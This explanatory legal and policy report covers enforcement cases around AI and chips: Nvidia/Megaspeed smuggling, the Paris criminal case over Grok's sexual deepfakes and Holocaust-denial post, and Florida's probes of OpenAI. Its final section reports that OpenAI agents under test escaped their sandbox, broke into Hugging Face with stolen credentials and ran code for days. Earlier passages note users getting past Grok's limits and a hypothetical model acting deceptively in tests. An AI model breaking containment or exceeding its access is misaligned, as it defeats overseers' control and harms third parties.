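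The records also help prove the fault element, which Coffee thought would be difficult for safety offences. Using a hair dryer to move serial numbers is strong evidence that someone was knowingly evading the export rules. The inspection of the dummy servers came too late to keep the real ones out of China, but it forced the smugglers either to admit the real ones were there or to commit another crime on camera.

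An AI developer that broke safety rules would leave less of this kind of evidence than the defendants in the chip cases. Prosecutors might be able to use its drafts to prove that a manager deleted a failed test result, but they would find it much harder to prove that the developer knew a test was too easy. Criminal penalties in an AI law would therefore work best against false statements and destroyed records, which most resemble the conduct in the chip cases.

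### Megaspeed and Nvidia

The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and a major buyer of Nvidia chips, has led to no public charges. It became a political scandal in late October 2026, when the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted an affair with her and resigned on 12 November. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied the directors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

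The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department gave the government's account in a joint statement. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. According to Lau and colleagues' summary, the *New York Times* reported that Commerce handed over the case only in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers had contacted the agents. The joint statement gives no date for the handover, so both accounts may be accurate. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the department.

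The US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the stated reason as a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips, and notes that the rule doesn't say a diversion occurred. One of the seven is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which called the listing erroneous and plans to challenge it.

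Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). But he denied that Nvidia had knowingly broken the rules, and said it had found no proof against Megaspeed. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* relays two other allegations from the press, one about the quantity of chips and one about shipments after June 2025.

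| Claim | Who makes it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smugglers have taken Nvidia chips to China | Huang, under oath | Admitted, without naming Megaspeed |
| Megaspeed helped move about $2 billion of chips to China | Press investigation, October 2025 | Under investigation; Megaspeed says it obeys the law |
| A Megaspeed subsidiary received Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" listing | *New York Times* | Nvidia says Commerce allowed the shipments |
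| Megaspeed poses a significant risk of diversion | Commerce Department | Official decision, which needs no proof of a breach |
| Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence | US officials, in press reports | Attorney General says investigators have reached no conclusion; China denies it |

Whether Nvidia is liable may depend on what its managers chose not to find out. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* notes that export law treats wilful avoidance as knowledge. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness". The Supreme Court defined that term in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case whose test criminal courts also use. A person must believe a fact is probably true and take deliberate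 steps to avoid confirming it, so forgetfulness or poor controls would not be enough.

Nvidia's general counsel gave House members a different account from Huang's, according to lawmakers who heard both in private. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that Huang told senators he had learned in 2024 of government investigations into Megaspeed, but couldn't recall when he learned that Nvidia had stopped selling to it. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying to investors when he said in November 2025 that Nvidia had found no diversion. Huang replied that his statements were truthful, and neither the lawmakers' accounts nor Warren's accusation is a finding against him.

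The 17 months between the visit to Megaspeed and its blacklisting matter whatever the investigation finds. Commerce needs only a risk to add a company to the Entity List, so it could have listed Megaspeed in June 2025 while the criminal investigation continued. Megaspeed already knew about the investigation because agents had interviewed its chief executive, so Commerce did not need to delay the listing to avoid alerting the company, as officials sometimes do with suspects.

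### How much smuggling goes undetected

The convictions show that prosecutors can win the cases they find, but the smugglers who get caught may be the careless ones. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 report by Grunewald and Fist for the Center for a New American Security, estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, 140,000 chips would be worth $3.5 billion.

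This range is too wide to calculate the chance of detection. The known cases are not trivial by comparison. The government says it has charged 17 defendants in six investigations over billions of dollars' worth of chips, but it charged most of them after the chips had left.

The penalties also deter some smugglers better than others. Suppose a broker earns $2 million on a $10 million shipment. A $20 million civil penalty would deter him if the chance of detection were above 10%, provided he could pay it. A shell company he set up last month could not pay it, which is an extreme form of Coffee's deterrence trap. Prison solves that problem for brokers in Texas or New York, but not for a fugitive like Chang or a buyer in China. The supplier has assets and a reputation to lose, but Huang told senators that the diversion happened several sales later, among "our customers' customers' customer",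 according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

### Enforcement and political priorities

Critics complain that enforcement depends on what the White House wants from China. On 8 December 2025, the day the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. Hsu had pleaded guilty to smuggling the same model. Prosecuting smugglers while licensing sales is legally consistent, because a licence lets the government choose the buyer, but it makes it harder to argue that each H200 in China is a grave threat. By May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped.

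The Commerce Department's blacklist, the Entity List, offers stronger evidence for the complaint. Before listing Megaspeed, Commerce had added nobody since October 2025, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Trump agreed a trade truce with China's president at the end of that month, though this may not be the only reason for the gap. Even the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, publicly blamed Commerce for the delay over Megaspeed, and Commerce acted 10 days later.

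The administration answers that it enforces the rules more strictly than its predecessor. The joint statement claims an eighteen-fold increase in monetary penalties over the Biden administration but doesn't explain the comparison. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for sales to Huawei. Eighteen times that penalty alone would be $5.4 billion, so the claim must rest on some narrower measure. The prosecutions are better evidence, because the Supermicro case went ahead while the White House was relaxing its policy on chip sales. Political priorities seem to affect licensing and blacklisting, which officials can decide quietly, more than criminal cases already before a judge.

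Congress may now reduce that discretion. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet released or passed the final text. One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell models to China for at least 18 months, whatever the president preferred. Another, the Match Act, covers chipmaking equipment.

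The Chip Security Act would do the most for enforcement because it aims to raise the chance of detection. It would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking might not be feasible, but days before the bills advanced, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud customers to use software that can locate its processors. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticised a March version of the bill for allowing Commerce to choose "periodic" audits instead, since a buyer who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it. The men who allegedly filled a warehouse with dummy servers had enough notice to prepare in this way.

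## Grok, X and the Paris prosecutor

Paris prosecutors are investigating Grok, an AI chatbot that users of X, Elon Musk's social network, can instruct in public posts. Most of the evidence the prosecutors need is on computers abroad. French police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026. The European Commission and Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, were already investigating X over Grok.

Musk's AI company, xAI, developed Grok. xAI bought X in March 2025, and Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI the day before the search, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In October 2026 SpaceX renamed the AI business SpaceX Super Intelligence.

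### Deepfakes and Holocaust denial

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok in large numbers to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated and posted about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, or roughly 190 a minute. About 23,000 of them showed children. Libnanews' *Grok* notes that this estimate is not a finding that every image was criminal.

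X announced in mid-January that Grok would no longer undress real people, but the new limits worked poorly. Vandoorne and Haq report in *French offices of Elon Musk's X platform raided by Paris cybercrime unit* that, according to the non-profit AI Forensics, users could still get sexualised images of individuals on 20 January. In early February, Reuters journalists got such images even after telling Grok that the people shown had not consented.

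Grok had also posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus", a claim that Holocaust deniers have long made. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in France. Grok later posted that its claim was wrong and cited evidence that the Nazis used Zyklon B to kill more than a million people at Auschwitz.

### What the regulators have done

The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the Act. The Commission objected that anyone could buy X's blue checkmarks, which could expose users to scams, and that X did not give researchers access to data. The fine did not concern Grok. X has asked the EU's General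 Court to annul it, and the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X's case, according to Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. In July the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the Act.

The Commission opened a separate investigation in January 2026 into whether X had assessed and limited the risks of adding Grok to its platform. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that the reports should have covered Grok, either as part of X or as a related system, though X might argue that it is a separate service.

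The public reports omit Grok, yet the Commission had reached no decision by early December. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports that the Commission has imposed only three fines under the DSA, on X and the online retailers Temu and AliExpress. The Commission says it needs careful proof because its decisions must withstand court challenges.

Ofcom has been investigating X under the UK's Online Safety Act since January. In October, it announced that it had gathered its evidence and would decide whether X had met its duties on illegal content. If Ofcom suspects a breach, it must send X a provisional view and consider X's reply before making a final decision.

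A gap in the Act prevents Ofcom from investigating images that people create in the standalone Grok service. Even so, after talks with Ofcom, the company stopped that service from generating images of real people in revealing clothes. It later blocked UK users from generating pornographic images there. Ofcom therefore persuaded the company to make changes that the regulator might not have been able to order, though the prospect of a stricter law may have helped.

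The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened investigations of X and xAI on the day of the Paris search. It is asking whether they used people's personal data lawfully and whether Grok had safeguards against harmful images. It does not appear to have announced an outcome.

In November, Virginia and Oregon became the first American states to sue over the images. Other states, including California, have their own inquiries. Boursorama's *La Virginie et l'Oregon poursuivent SpaceX d'Elon Musk* reports that both states accuse SpaceX of misleading consumers about Grok's safety while promoting its "spicy" mode. Because the states are suing under consumer protection law, the cases depend largely on what the company promised, not on whether it wanted anyone to make the images. The company has condemned sexual content involving minors and nonconsensual explicit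 images of real people.

Indonesia and Malaysia acted faster than any of these authorities. They blocked Grok in January, then lifted the blocks after X took measures against misuse. The February tests by Reuters suggest that a government can lift a block before the company has solved the problem. Satter, Wang and Dastin reported that SpaceX warned investors it could lose access to some markets because of inquiries.

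### From a complaint about algorithms to a search

The French criminal case began a year before the deepfake scandal. In January 2025 the Paris prosecutors' cybercrime unit opened an investigation after a French lawmaker alleged that X's algorithms were biased. That July the prosecutors asked for access to X's recommendation algorithm and data on users' posts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Snubs French in Case Over Grok Sexual Images, AFP Says* (2026). Musk called the investigation politically motivated.

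On 2 January 2026 two lawmakers alerted the prosecutors to the sexual deepfakes, and the prosecutors added them to the existing investigation. A month later the cybercrime unit and the gendarmerie, one of France's national police forces, searched X's offices. Officers from Europol, the EU's police agency, were present. The prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive until July 2025, to voluntary interviews on 20 April. They also summoned X employees as witnesses.

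In March the prosecutors wrote to the US Justice Department and the SEC. According to Fortune (2026), they suspected that someone had staged the controversy over Grok's images to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing planned for June. No court has tested this theory.

Neither Musk nor Yaccarino came to the interviews. In early May the prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge.

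| Authority | Track | Opened | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, checkmarks and data access | Civil | 2023 | €120 million fine, which X is challenging in court |
| European Commission, Grok | Civil | January 2026 | No decision |
| Ofcom | Civil | January 2026 | Evidence gathered by October; no provisional view announced at that point |
| UK Information Commissioner | Civil | February 2026 | Apparently still open |
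| Virginia and Oregon | Civil | November 2026 (lawsuits) | Before the state courts |
| Paris prosecutors | Criminal | January 2025 | Apparently still with the investigating judges |

### Which suspected offences involve Grok

BetaNews' *French authorities summon Elon Musk after raiding X offices* (2026) reproduces the prosecutors' list of seven suspected offences. Some concern the chatbot's output, and others concern how X runs its platform.

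| Suspected offence | Main concern |
|---|---|
| Complicity in possessing sexual images of minors | Platform and chatbot |
| Complicity in distributing such images as an organised group | Platform and chatbot |
| Sexual deepfakes of real people | Chatbot |
| Denial of crimes against humanity | Chatbot |
| Fraudulent extraction of data from a computer system | Platform |
| Distorting the operation of a computer system | Platform, especially its algorithms |
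| Running an illegal online platform as an organised group | Platform |

French law generally requires intent for offences this serious, and an accomplice must have helped knowingly. A company can be guilty only through what its governing bodies or representatives did on its behalf. The prosecutors therefore need to find people at X or xAI who knew what Grok was doing.

That may be possible for the images. Users asked for them, so the users are the obvious main offenders, and the companies supplied the means. In the first days of the scandal, managers might have been able to claim they did not know. By mid-January they had announced new limits, so they clearly knew. Images Grok generated after that date are probably better evidence against them.

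The Holocaust post is harder to prosecute because, as far as anyone knows, nobody at xAI chose its words. In this way it resembles the hypothetical model that learned to behave deceptively in tests without its developer intending it. Prosecutors would have to connect the post to a human decision, such as an instruction that made such claims more likely or a choice to leave the post online.

If someone did stage the controversy, that would show both motive and intent. Vergnolle argues more broadly that the company removed Grok's safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites a press report that only two or three people worked on Grok's safety team for most of 2025. For a regulator, that may be strong evidence of neglect, but neglect alone does not show that the company knowingly helped users to break the law.

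### What French prosecutors and judges can order

Until May the case was a preliminary inquiry, which a prosecutor directs. She can demand documents, order searches and have the police question people. If the occupant does not consent to a search, a judge must authorise it, and the suspected offence must carry at least three years in prison.

In a judicial investigation, an investigating judge takes over and must look for evidence in the suspect's favour as well as against him. The judge can order searches without the occupant's consent, appoint technical experts, issue arrest warrants and, in serious cases, have the police tap phones. At the end, the judge either drops the case or sends it to trial.

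The judge can also place someone "under formal investigation" if there is serious or consistent evidence that the person took part in an offence. This is often translated as "charging", but it comes before any decision to hold a trial. It lets the suspect's lawyers see the case file and lets the judge impose bail conditions.

The prosecutors want this status for Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp, xAI and its holding company. If they ignore a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Musk therefore cannot stop the case by staying away. A warrant could also make it risky for him to visit other EU countries, which normally carry out each other's arrest warrants.

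The judges do not appear to have decided yet whether to place Musk under formal investigation. Noude (2026) reports in *Elon Musk* that in late August Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime unit, was about to publish a book calling for them to do so. French prosecutors can argue that a suspect is guilty, since the judges are independent of them, but a book about an open case makes it easier for X to claim bias.

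### Evidence outside France

The police in Paris could take documents, phones and computers, but they have not published a list of what they took. Those items might show how local staff handled complaints. They are less likely to include Grok's training records or messages between its engineers, because most of the relevant staff, models and logs are abroad.

French law lets officers searching premises use a computer there to access data stored elsewhere. If they know the data is in another country, they must respect international agreements. One of these, the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, lets them access such data with the consent of someone entitled to disclose it. Without that consent, they generally need the other country's help. German prosecutors faced a similar limit with Belgian servers in the Volkswagen case.

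The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 18 April that the US Justice Department had rejected several French requests for help, including ones to compel interviews with Musk and X executives. The department argued in a letter that France was using criminal law to regulate "a public square for the free expression of ideas and opinions", and that this was contrary to the First Amendment, according to Reuters. Paris prosecutors said they had no knowledge of the letter, CP24 (2026) reports. The department had addressed it to France's justice ministry, so it may not have reached them yet.

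The American argument is stronger for some offences than for others. The First Amendment protects much political speech and even Holocaust denial, so the department could reasonably object to helping with those parts of the case. But the amendment does not protect sexual images of real children, and in 2025 Congress made it a federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes without consent. A French request limited to those images would be harder to refuse on free speech grounds.

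Since August 2026, an EU regulation on electronic evidence has also let French judicial authorities order an online service to produce certain data, even if the data are stored outside the EU. This could help investigators get users' prompts and the images Grok produced in response. The regulation probably does not cover internal messages in which managers discussed Grok's safeguards, and a company can object if American law forbids disclosure. An AI law could make internal evidence easier to obtain by requiring foreign developers to keep copies of their safety test records with a local representative.

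### A search meant to obtain compliance

X denies wrongdoing. It called the search "an abusive act of law enforcement theater", and Musk called it a "political attack". X also complained that the investigation "distorts French law, circumvents due process, and endangers free speech" (Uren, 2026, *Musk Snubs French Authorities*).

The prosecutors said in February that they were taking a constructive approach, with the ultimate aim of making X comply with French law. The interviews would let executives explain what compliance measures they were considering. This approach sounds more like a regulator's than a prosecutor's. In the American tax and securities cases, the question was whether officials had used civil powers to build a criminal case. X can ask whether prosecutors used criminal powers to get changes that a regulator would normally order.

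French law allows a search to find evidence of an offence, but not to put pressure on a company. The prosecutors suspected seven offences, so their wish for compliance does not by itself make the search improper. But it makes X's position less clear than it would be with a regulator, which can order specific changes and close the case when the company makes them. X can't be sure that better safeguards would end the French case, and an executive who described them in an interview might be admitting that the old ones were inadequate.

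Under the DSA, only the Commission can enforce the largest platforms' duty to manage risks across their services. If the prosecutors demanded a general overhaul of X's risk controls, they would be enforcing that duty themselves, with the added threat of prison. If they only want X to stop distributing illegal images, they are applying ordinary criminal law.

Pressure from prosecutors can work. The same Paris unit investigated Telegram, a messaging company that had ignored requests from French investigators. Police arrested its founder, Pavel Durov, in August 2024, and about a month later Telegram changed its terms so that it could give authorities data on some suspects. Uren doubts that such pressure would work as well on Musk, an American citizen whose government supports him. He adds that X, unlike Telegram before the arrest, enforces its rules, though imperfectly.

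So far the results support Uren. Grok's first restrictions came before the search, and several later ones followed talks with Ofcom. No known change is clearly due to the Paris prosecutors, although a company facing many authorities may not say which of them led it to act. The request in May also moved the case away from compliance, because better safeguards now would not change whether X or its managers committed crimes in January.

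### Can Brussels and Paris both punish X?

European law restricts punishing someone twice for the same facts, a principle called *ne bis in idem*. A protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights applies it within a single country. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights applies it across the EU when EU law is involved, so it could cover a European Commission fine and a French criminal conviction.

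A company can rely on the Charter only if both proceedings are criminal in nature and concern the same person and the same facts, and one of them has ended in a final decision. A large Commission fine might count as criminal whatever the DSA calls it, as Italy's competition fine did in *Menarini*.

Even then, the authorities can sometimes justify a second punishment. In *A and B v. Norway* (2016), two taxpayers had failed to declare profits from selling shares. Each had to pay a 30% tax penalty, and a criminal court then sentenced each to a year in prison. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation because the two proceedings were closely connected in substance and time. It considered:

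- whether they had complementary purposes
- whether the taxpayers could have foreseen both
- whether the authorities avoided collecting and assessing the evidence twice
- whether the second penalty took account of the first

The third factor favours authorities that share evidence, and firewalls such as Japan's restrict that sharing. A country with a strict firewall could still share evidence in one direction or through senior officials, but it would need to plan for this.

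The EU's Court of Justice set out its own test in *bpost* (2022). Belgium's postal regulator had fined the postal company bpost €2.3 million over its discount system, and the competition authority had fined it €37.4 million over the same system. A Belgian court annulled the first fine. The Court of Justice held that the second could be lawful if the two laws pursued different legitimate aims and clear rules made the double proceedings predictable. The authorities also had to coordinate, act within a similar period and keep the total penalty proportionate to the offence. The Court of Justice held that "the same facts" must be identical, not just similar.

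X could not use the existing €120 million fine to block the Paris case, because the fine is not final and concerns checkmarks and researchers' access to data rather than sexual images. Noude says X was fined for failing to fight disinformation and hate speech, which would be closer to the Paris case, but the published reasons for the fine do not support that description.

X would have a better argument if the Commission fined it over Grok and a French court then convicted it of helping to distribute the same images. The Commission could reply that it fined X for poor risk assessment, which it could have punished even if no user had made an illegal image. That reply would be convincing for the pages missing from X's risk reports, but weaker for a failure to stop the images in January, which is also central to the French case.

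If a court decided the facts were identical, the French authorities would have to satisfy the *bpost* conditions. They would probably meet the first, because managing platform risks and punishing crimes are different aims. Coordination could be harder to prove, because the Paris case began a year before the Commission's Grok investigation and the two authorities answer to different governments.

The order in which the decisions became final would also matter. Italy's competition authority fined Volkswagen €5 million in 2016 over its emissions software, and German prosecutors later fined it €1 billion. The German fine became final while the Italian one was still under appeal. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that the Italian fine could not stand if it was criminal in nature and concerned the same facts, unless the authorities had met conditions like those in *bpost*. A quick French conviction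 could similarly threaten a Commission fine that came later or was not yet final.

A French fine on a company would probably be much smaller than one from Brussels. The basic deepfake offence carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to ma.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*. French law multiplies the maximum fine by five for companies, to €300,000. For distributing sexual images of minors as an organised group, the maximum company fine is €2.5 million. That is about 2% of the fine X has already received from Brussels, so the law on double punishment could spare X the smaller penalty and leave it with the larger one.

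Musk and Yaccarino could not use a fine on X to escape prosecution, because they and the company are different legal persons. The Court of Justice confirmed this in *Orsi and Baldetti* (2017), where Italy had imposed tax penalties on companies and then prosecuted their managers. X Corp, xAI and SpaceX are separate companies, but Musk controls all three, so it may be less clear whether they count as the same person. A British fine would not block the Paris case either, because the UK is outside the EU and has not joined the Convention protocol.

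## OpenAI under civil and criminal investigation in the United States

American authorities are investigating OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, over two events. In Florida, a man accused of a mass shooting had talked to ChatGPT beforehand, and the state is investigating whether the company is also criminally responsible. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, although no human is known to have told them to. By early December, OpenAI faced civil suits over both events but apparently no criminal charges.

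### Florida's four steps

Prosecutors have charged Phoenix Ikner with killing two people and wounding several others at Florida State University on 17 April 2025. A year later, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, began investigating OpenAI, whose chatbot Ikner had used.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Track |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April | General inquiry into OpenAI | Apparently civil |
| 21 April | Criminal investigation of OpenAI's part in the shooting | Criminal |
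| 1 June | Lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | Civil |
| 28 September | Request for a court order restricting new models | Civil |

The general inquiry was broad. According to CBS News' *Florida launches investigation into ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, over alleged risks to minors*, Uthmeier mentioned self-harm among children, the shooting and the risk that China's government might exploit OpenAI's data. He announced the criminal investigation 12 days later, after prosecutors had read the chat logs.

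The lawsuit accuses OpenAI of selling ChatGPT as safe while hiding its dangers, especially to children. OpenAI moved the case to federal court on 2 July because one of its ten counts relies on a federal rule about children's data (Tom's Hardware, *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*). A federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). By then, the two sides had argued for more than two months about which court should hear it.

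Florida is seeking up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. In a similar case against Meta, a New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations and imposed $375 million in penalties. At Florida's maximum, 75,000 violations would total $750 million.

### Can a company be a party to a user's crime?

Under Florida law, someone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) sets out this theory and quotes Uthmeier as saying that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder." According to FOX 13 Tampa Bay's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, he said the chatbot had advised the gunman on which gun and ammunition to use, and when and where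 to find the most people on campus.

ChatGPT is not a person, so prosecutors would have to show that OpenAI is guilty through its employees. Under Florida's standard jury instructions, a person who helps with a crime must have consciously intended it to happen and must have done or said something meant to bring it about. OpenAI's engineers wanted ChatGPT to answer questions well, and no one has shown that any of them wanted Ikner to shoot anybody or knew that he might.

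Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for lawyers, compares two federal prosecutions that help show when serving customers who break the law becomes a crime. Employees of Backpage, a website full of prostitution advertisements, rewrote the advertisements to hide what was being sold and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own checks. Two executives pleaded guilty and juries convicted three more. FedEx shipped drugs for illegal online pharmacies, allegedly after repeated warnings from officials. But it gave those pharmacies the same service as everyone else, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial.

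Just Security draws three questions about a company's intent from these cases: how detailed its help was, whether the help mainly benefited criminals, and whether the company built its business around them. The advice that Uthmeier describes was detailed, and if a friend had given it to Ikner after hearing what he planned, a jury might well infer intent. OpenAI looks more like FedEx on the other two questions, and it has made the same argument, calling ChatGPT a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use for legitimate purposes, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026). The detail of the advice is also weaker evidence of intent than it was against Backpage, whose employees could see what they were editing.

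OpenAI could also invoke Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability under state law for content that someone else provided. That defence is probably weak here because ChatGPT generated the answers.

Uthmeier said he would look at "who knew what, designed what or should have done more", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. That description goes beyond intent, since failing to do more is usually negligence. Florida's offence of manslaughter by culpable negligence requires no intent to kill, but it does require reckless disregard for human life. Prosecutors would also have to show that the company's conduct caused the deaths despite the gunman's own decision to shoot.

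Such cases against manufacturers have rarely succeeded. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a fire in one of its Pintos, arguing that executives knew the fuel tank was dangerous and left it alone to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" against Uber and charged the distracted backup driver instead.

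In September Uthmeier proposed a law with criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). That may suggest he doubts existing law is enough.

### What the criminal subpoena asks for

The Office of Statewide Prosecution, part of Uthmeier's department, gave OpenAI until 1 May to respond to its subpoena. The office demanded the company's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm others or themselves, and on reporting crimes to the police, for the period from 1 March 2024 to 17 April 2026. It also demanded OpenAI's public statements about the attack, a list of everyone working on ChatGPT, and charts of senior managers on three dates, the last of which was the day of the shooting.

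Staff lists help prosecutors decide whom to question, and policies show what employees were supposed to do when a user seemed dangerous. According to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026), Uthmeier said he would use the policies and training materials to decide whether to charge the company. These documents could reveal carelessness, but they are unlikely to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to help a murderer.

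The published list leaves out any record of OpenAI's systems flagging Ikner's account or of an employee reading his chats, which might be the best evidence of knowledge. Such records can exist. OpenAI had flagged the account of the alleged gunman in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in 2025 but had not told the police, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Engadget relays. A record like that would not be enough for accomplice liability, because knowing about a danger and ignoring it is different from wanting the crime to happen. It would help much more with a charge based on recklessness.

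The civil suit may produce more evidence than the criminal investigation because it lets Florida demand documents on every disputed claim and question witnesses under oath. Florida alleges, among other things, that OpenAI squeezed the safety evaluation of its GPT-4o model into one week to release the model before a Google launch. Separately, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June.

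### The risks of running both

The Florida Attorney General's Office's release *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) announced the civil suit and mentioned that the criminal investigation was continuing. Everyone involved therefore knows about both, which removes the danger of deceit that arose in *Tweel*. The suit also has its own purposes, such as protecting children's data, so OpenAI would struggle to show that Florida brought it solely to collect evidence for a prosecution.

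The arrangement is harder on individuals. Altman is a defendant in the civil suit, and a prosecutor could later use anything he says in it. He can refuse to answer, but American courts generally let a civil jury hold a witness's silence against him, which a criminal jury is not allowed to do. Employees on the prosecutors' list would face a similar choice if Florida's civil lawyers questioned them.

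Defendants facing both a civil suit and a criminal investigation often ask the civil judge to wait until the criminal case is over. If OpenAI asked and the judge agreed, Florida's suit could stall for years, delaying any changes to ChatGPT that the state wants the court to order. The delay would result from Uthmeier's own criminal investigation, which may never lead to charges.

Uthmeier can also use one case as leverage in negotiating the other. OpenAI might pay more to settle the civil suit if it expected the criminal investigation to end too. Florida's rules for lawyers forbid threatening criminal charges solely to gain an advantage in a civil matter, but an outsider would struggle to prove that this was the only reason for a threat. Japan's competition authority keeps separate staff for civil and criminal cases, but Uthmeier's office has not announced any such separation.

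An office that runs both the civil and criminal investigations can compare all the evidence and avoid asking OpenAI for the same records twice. It can also seek changes to the product now, while prosecutors are still working out whether they have a case. Two offices could also do this if they were allowed to cooperate.

### The request to restrict new models

On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that applies before any trial. It would stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight and block children from using ChatGPT. Uthmeier wrote that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast," and the motion relies partly on Altman's calls for the industry to slow down and on the Hugging Face intrusion.

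A party seeking a temporary injunction in Florida usually has to show that it is likely to win, that it will otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, and that the order serves the public interest. Altman's statements may help Florida show the third but are less useful for the first two. Florida sued over deception and harm to the public in June, a month before the intrusion, and a judge may wonder why those claims justify restricting research that takes place largely in California. An order limited to children's accounts would fit the lawsuit much better.

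The request still appeared to be pending in late October, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, and there seems to have been no ruling by early December. Other states have copied the lawsuit without waiting for the result. On 14 October, eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state courts over the marketing and design of ChatGPT (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

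### How the agents reached Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July, OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its agents could find and exploit software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an environment without access to outside systems.

According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the agents found a way out to an outside computer and used it to attack Hugging Face's dataset processor, which had two flaws. One exposed files containing passwords and other credentials, and the other let the agents run their own code on one of the company's working machines. They stayed inside for about two and a half days. Hugging Face said the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected to ExploitGym or a similar test.

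Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not notice the intrusion until well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI knew about it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

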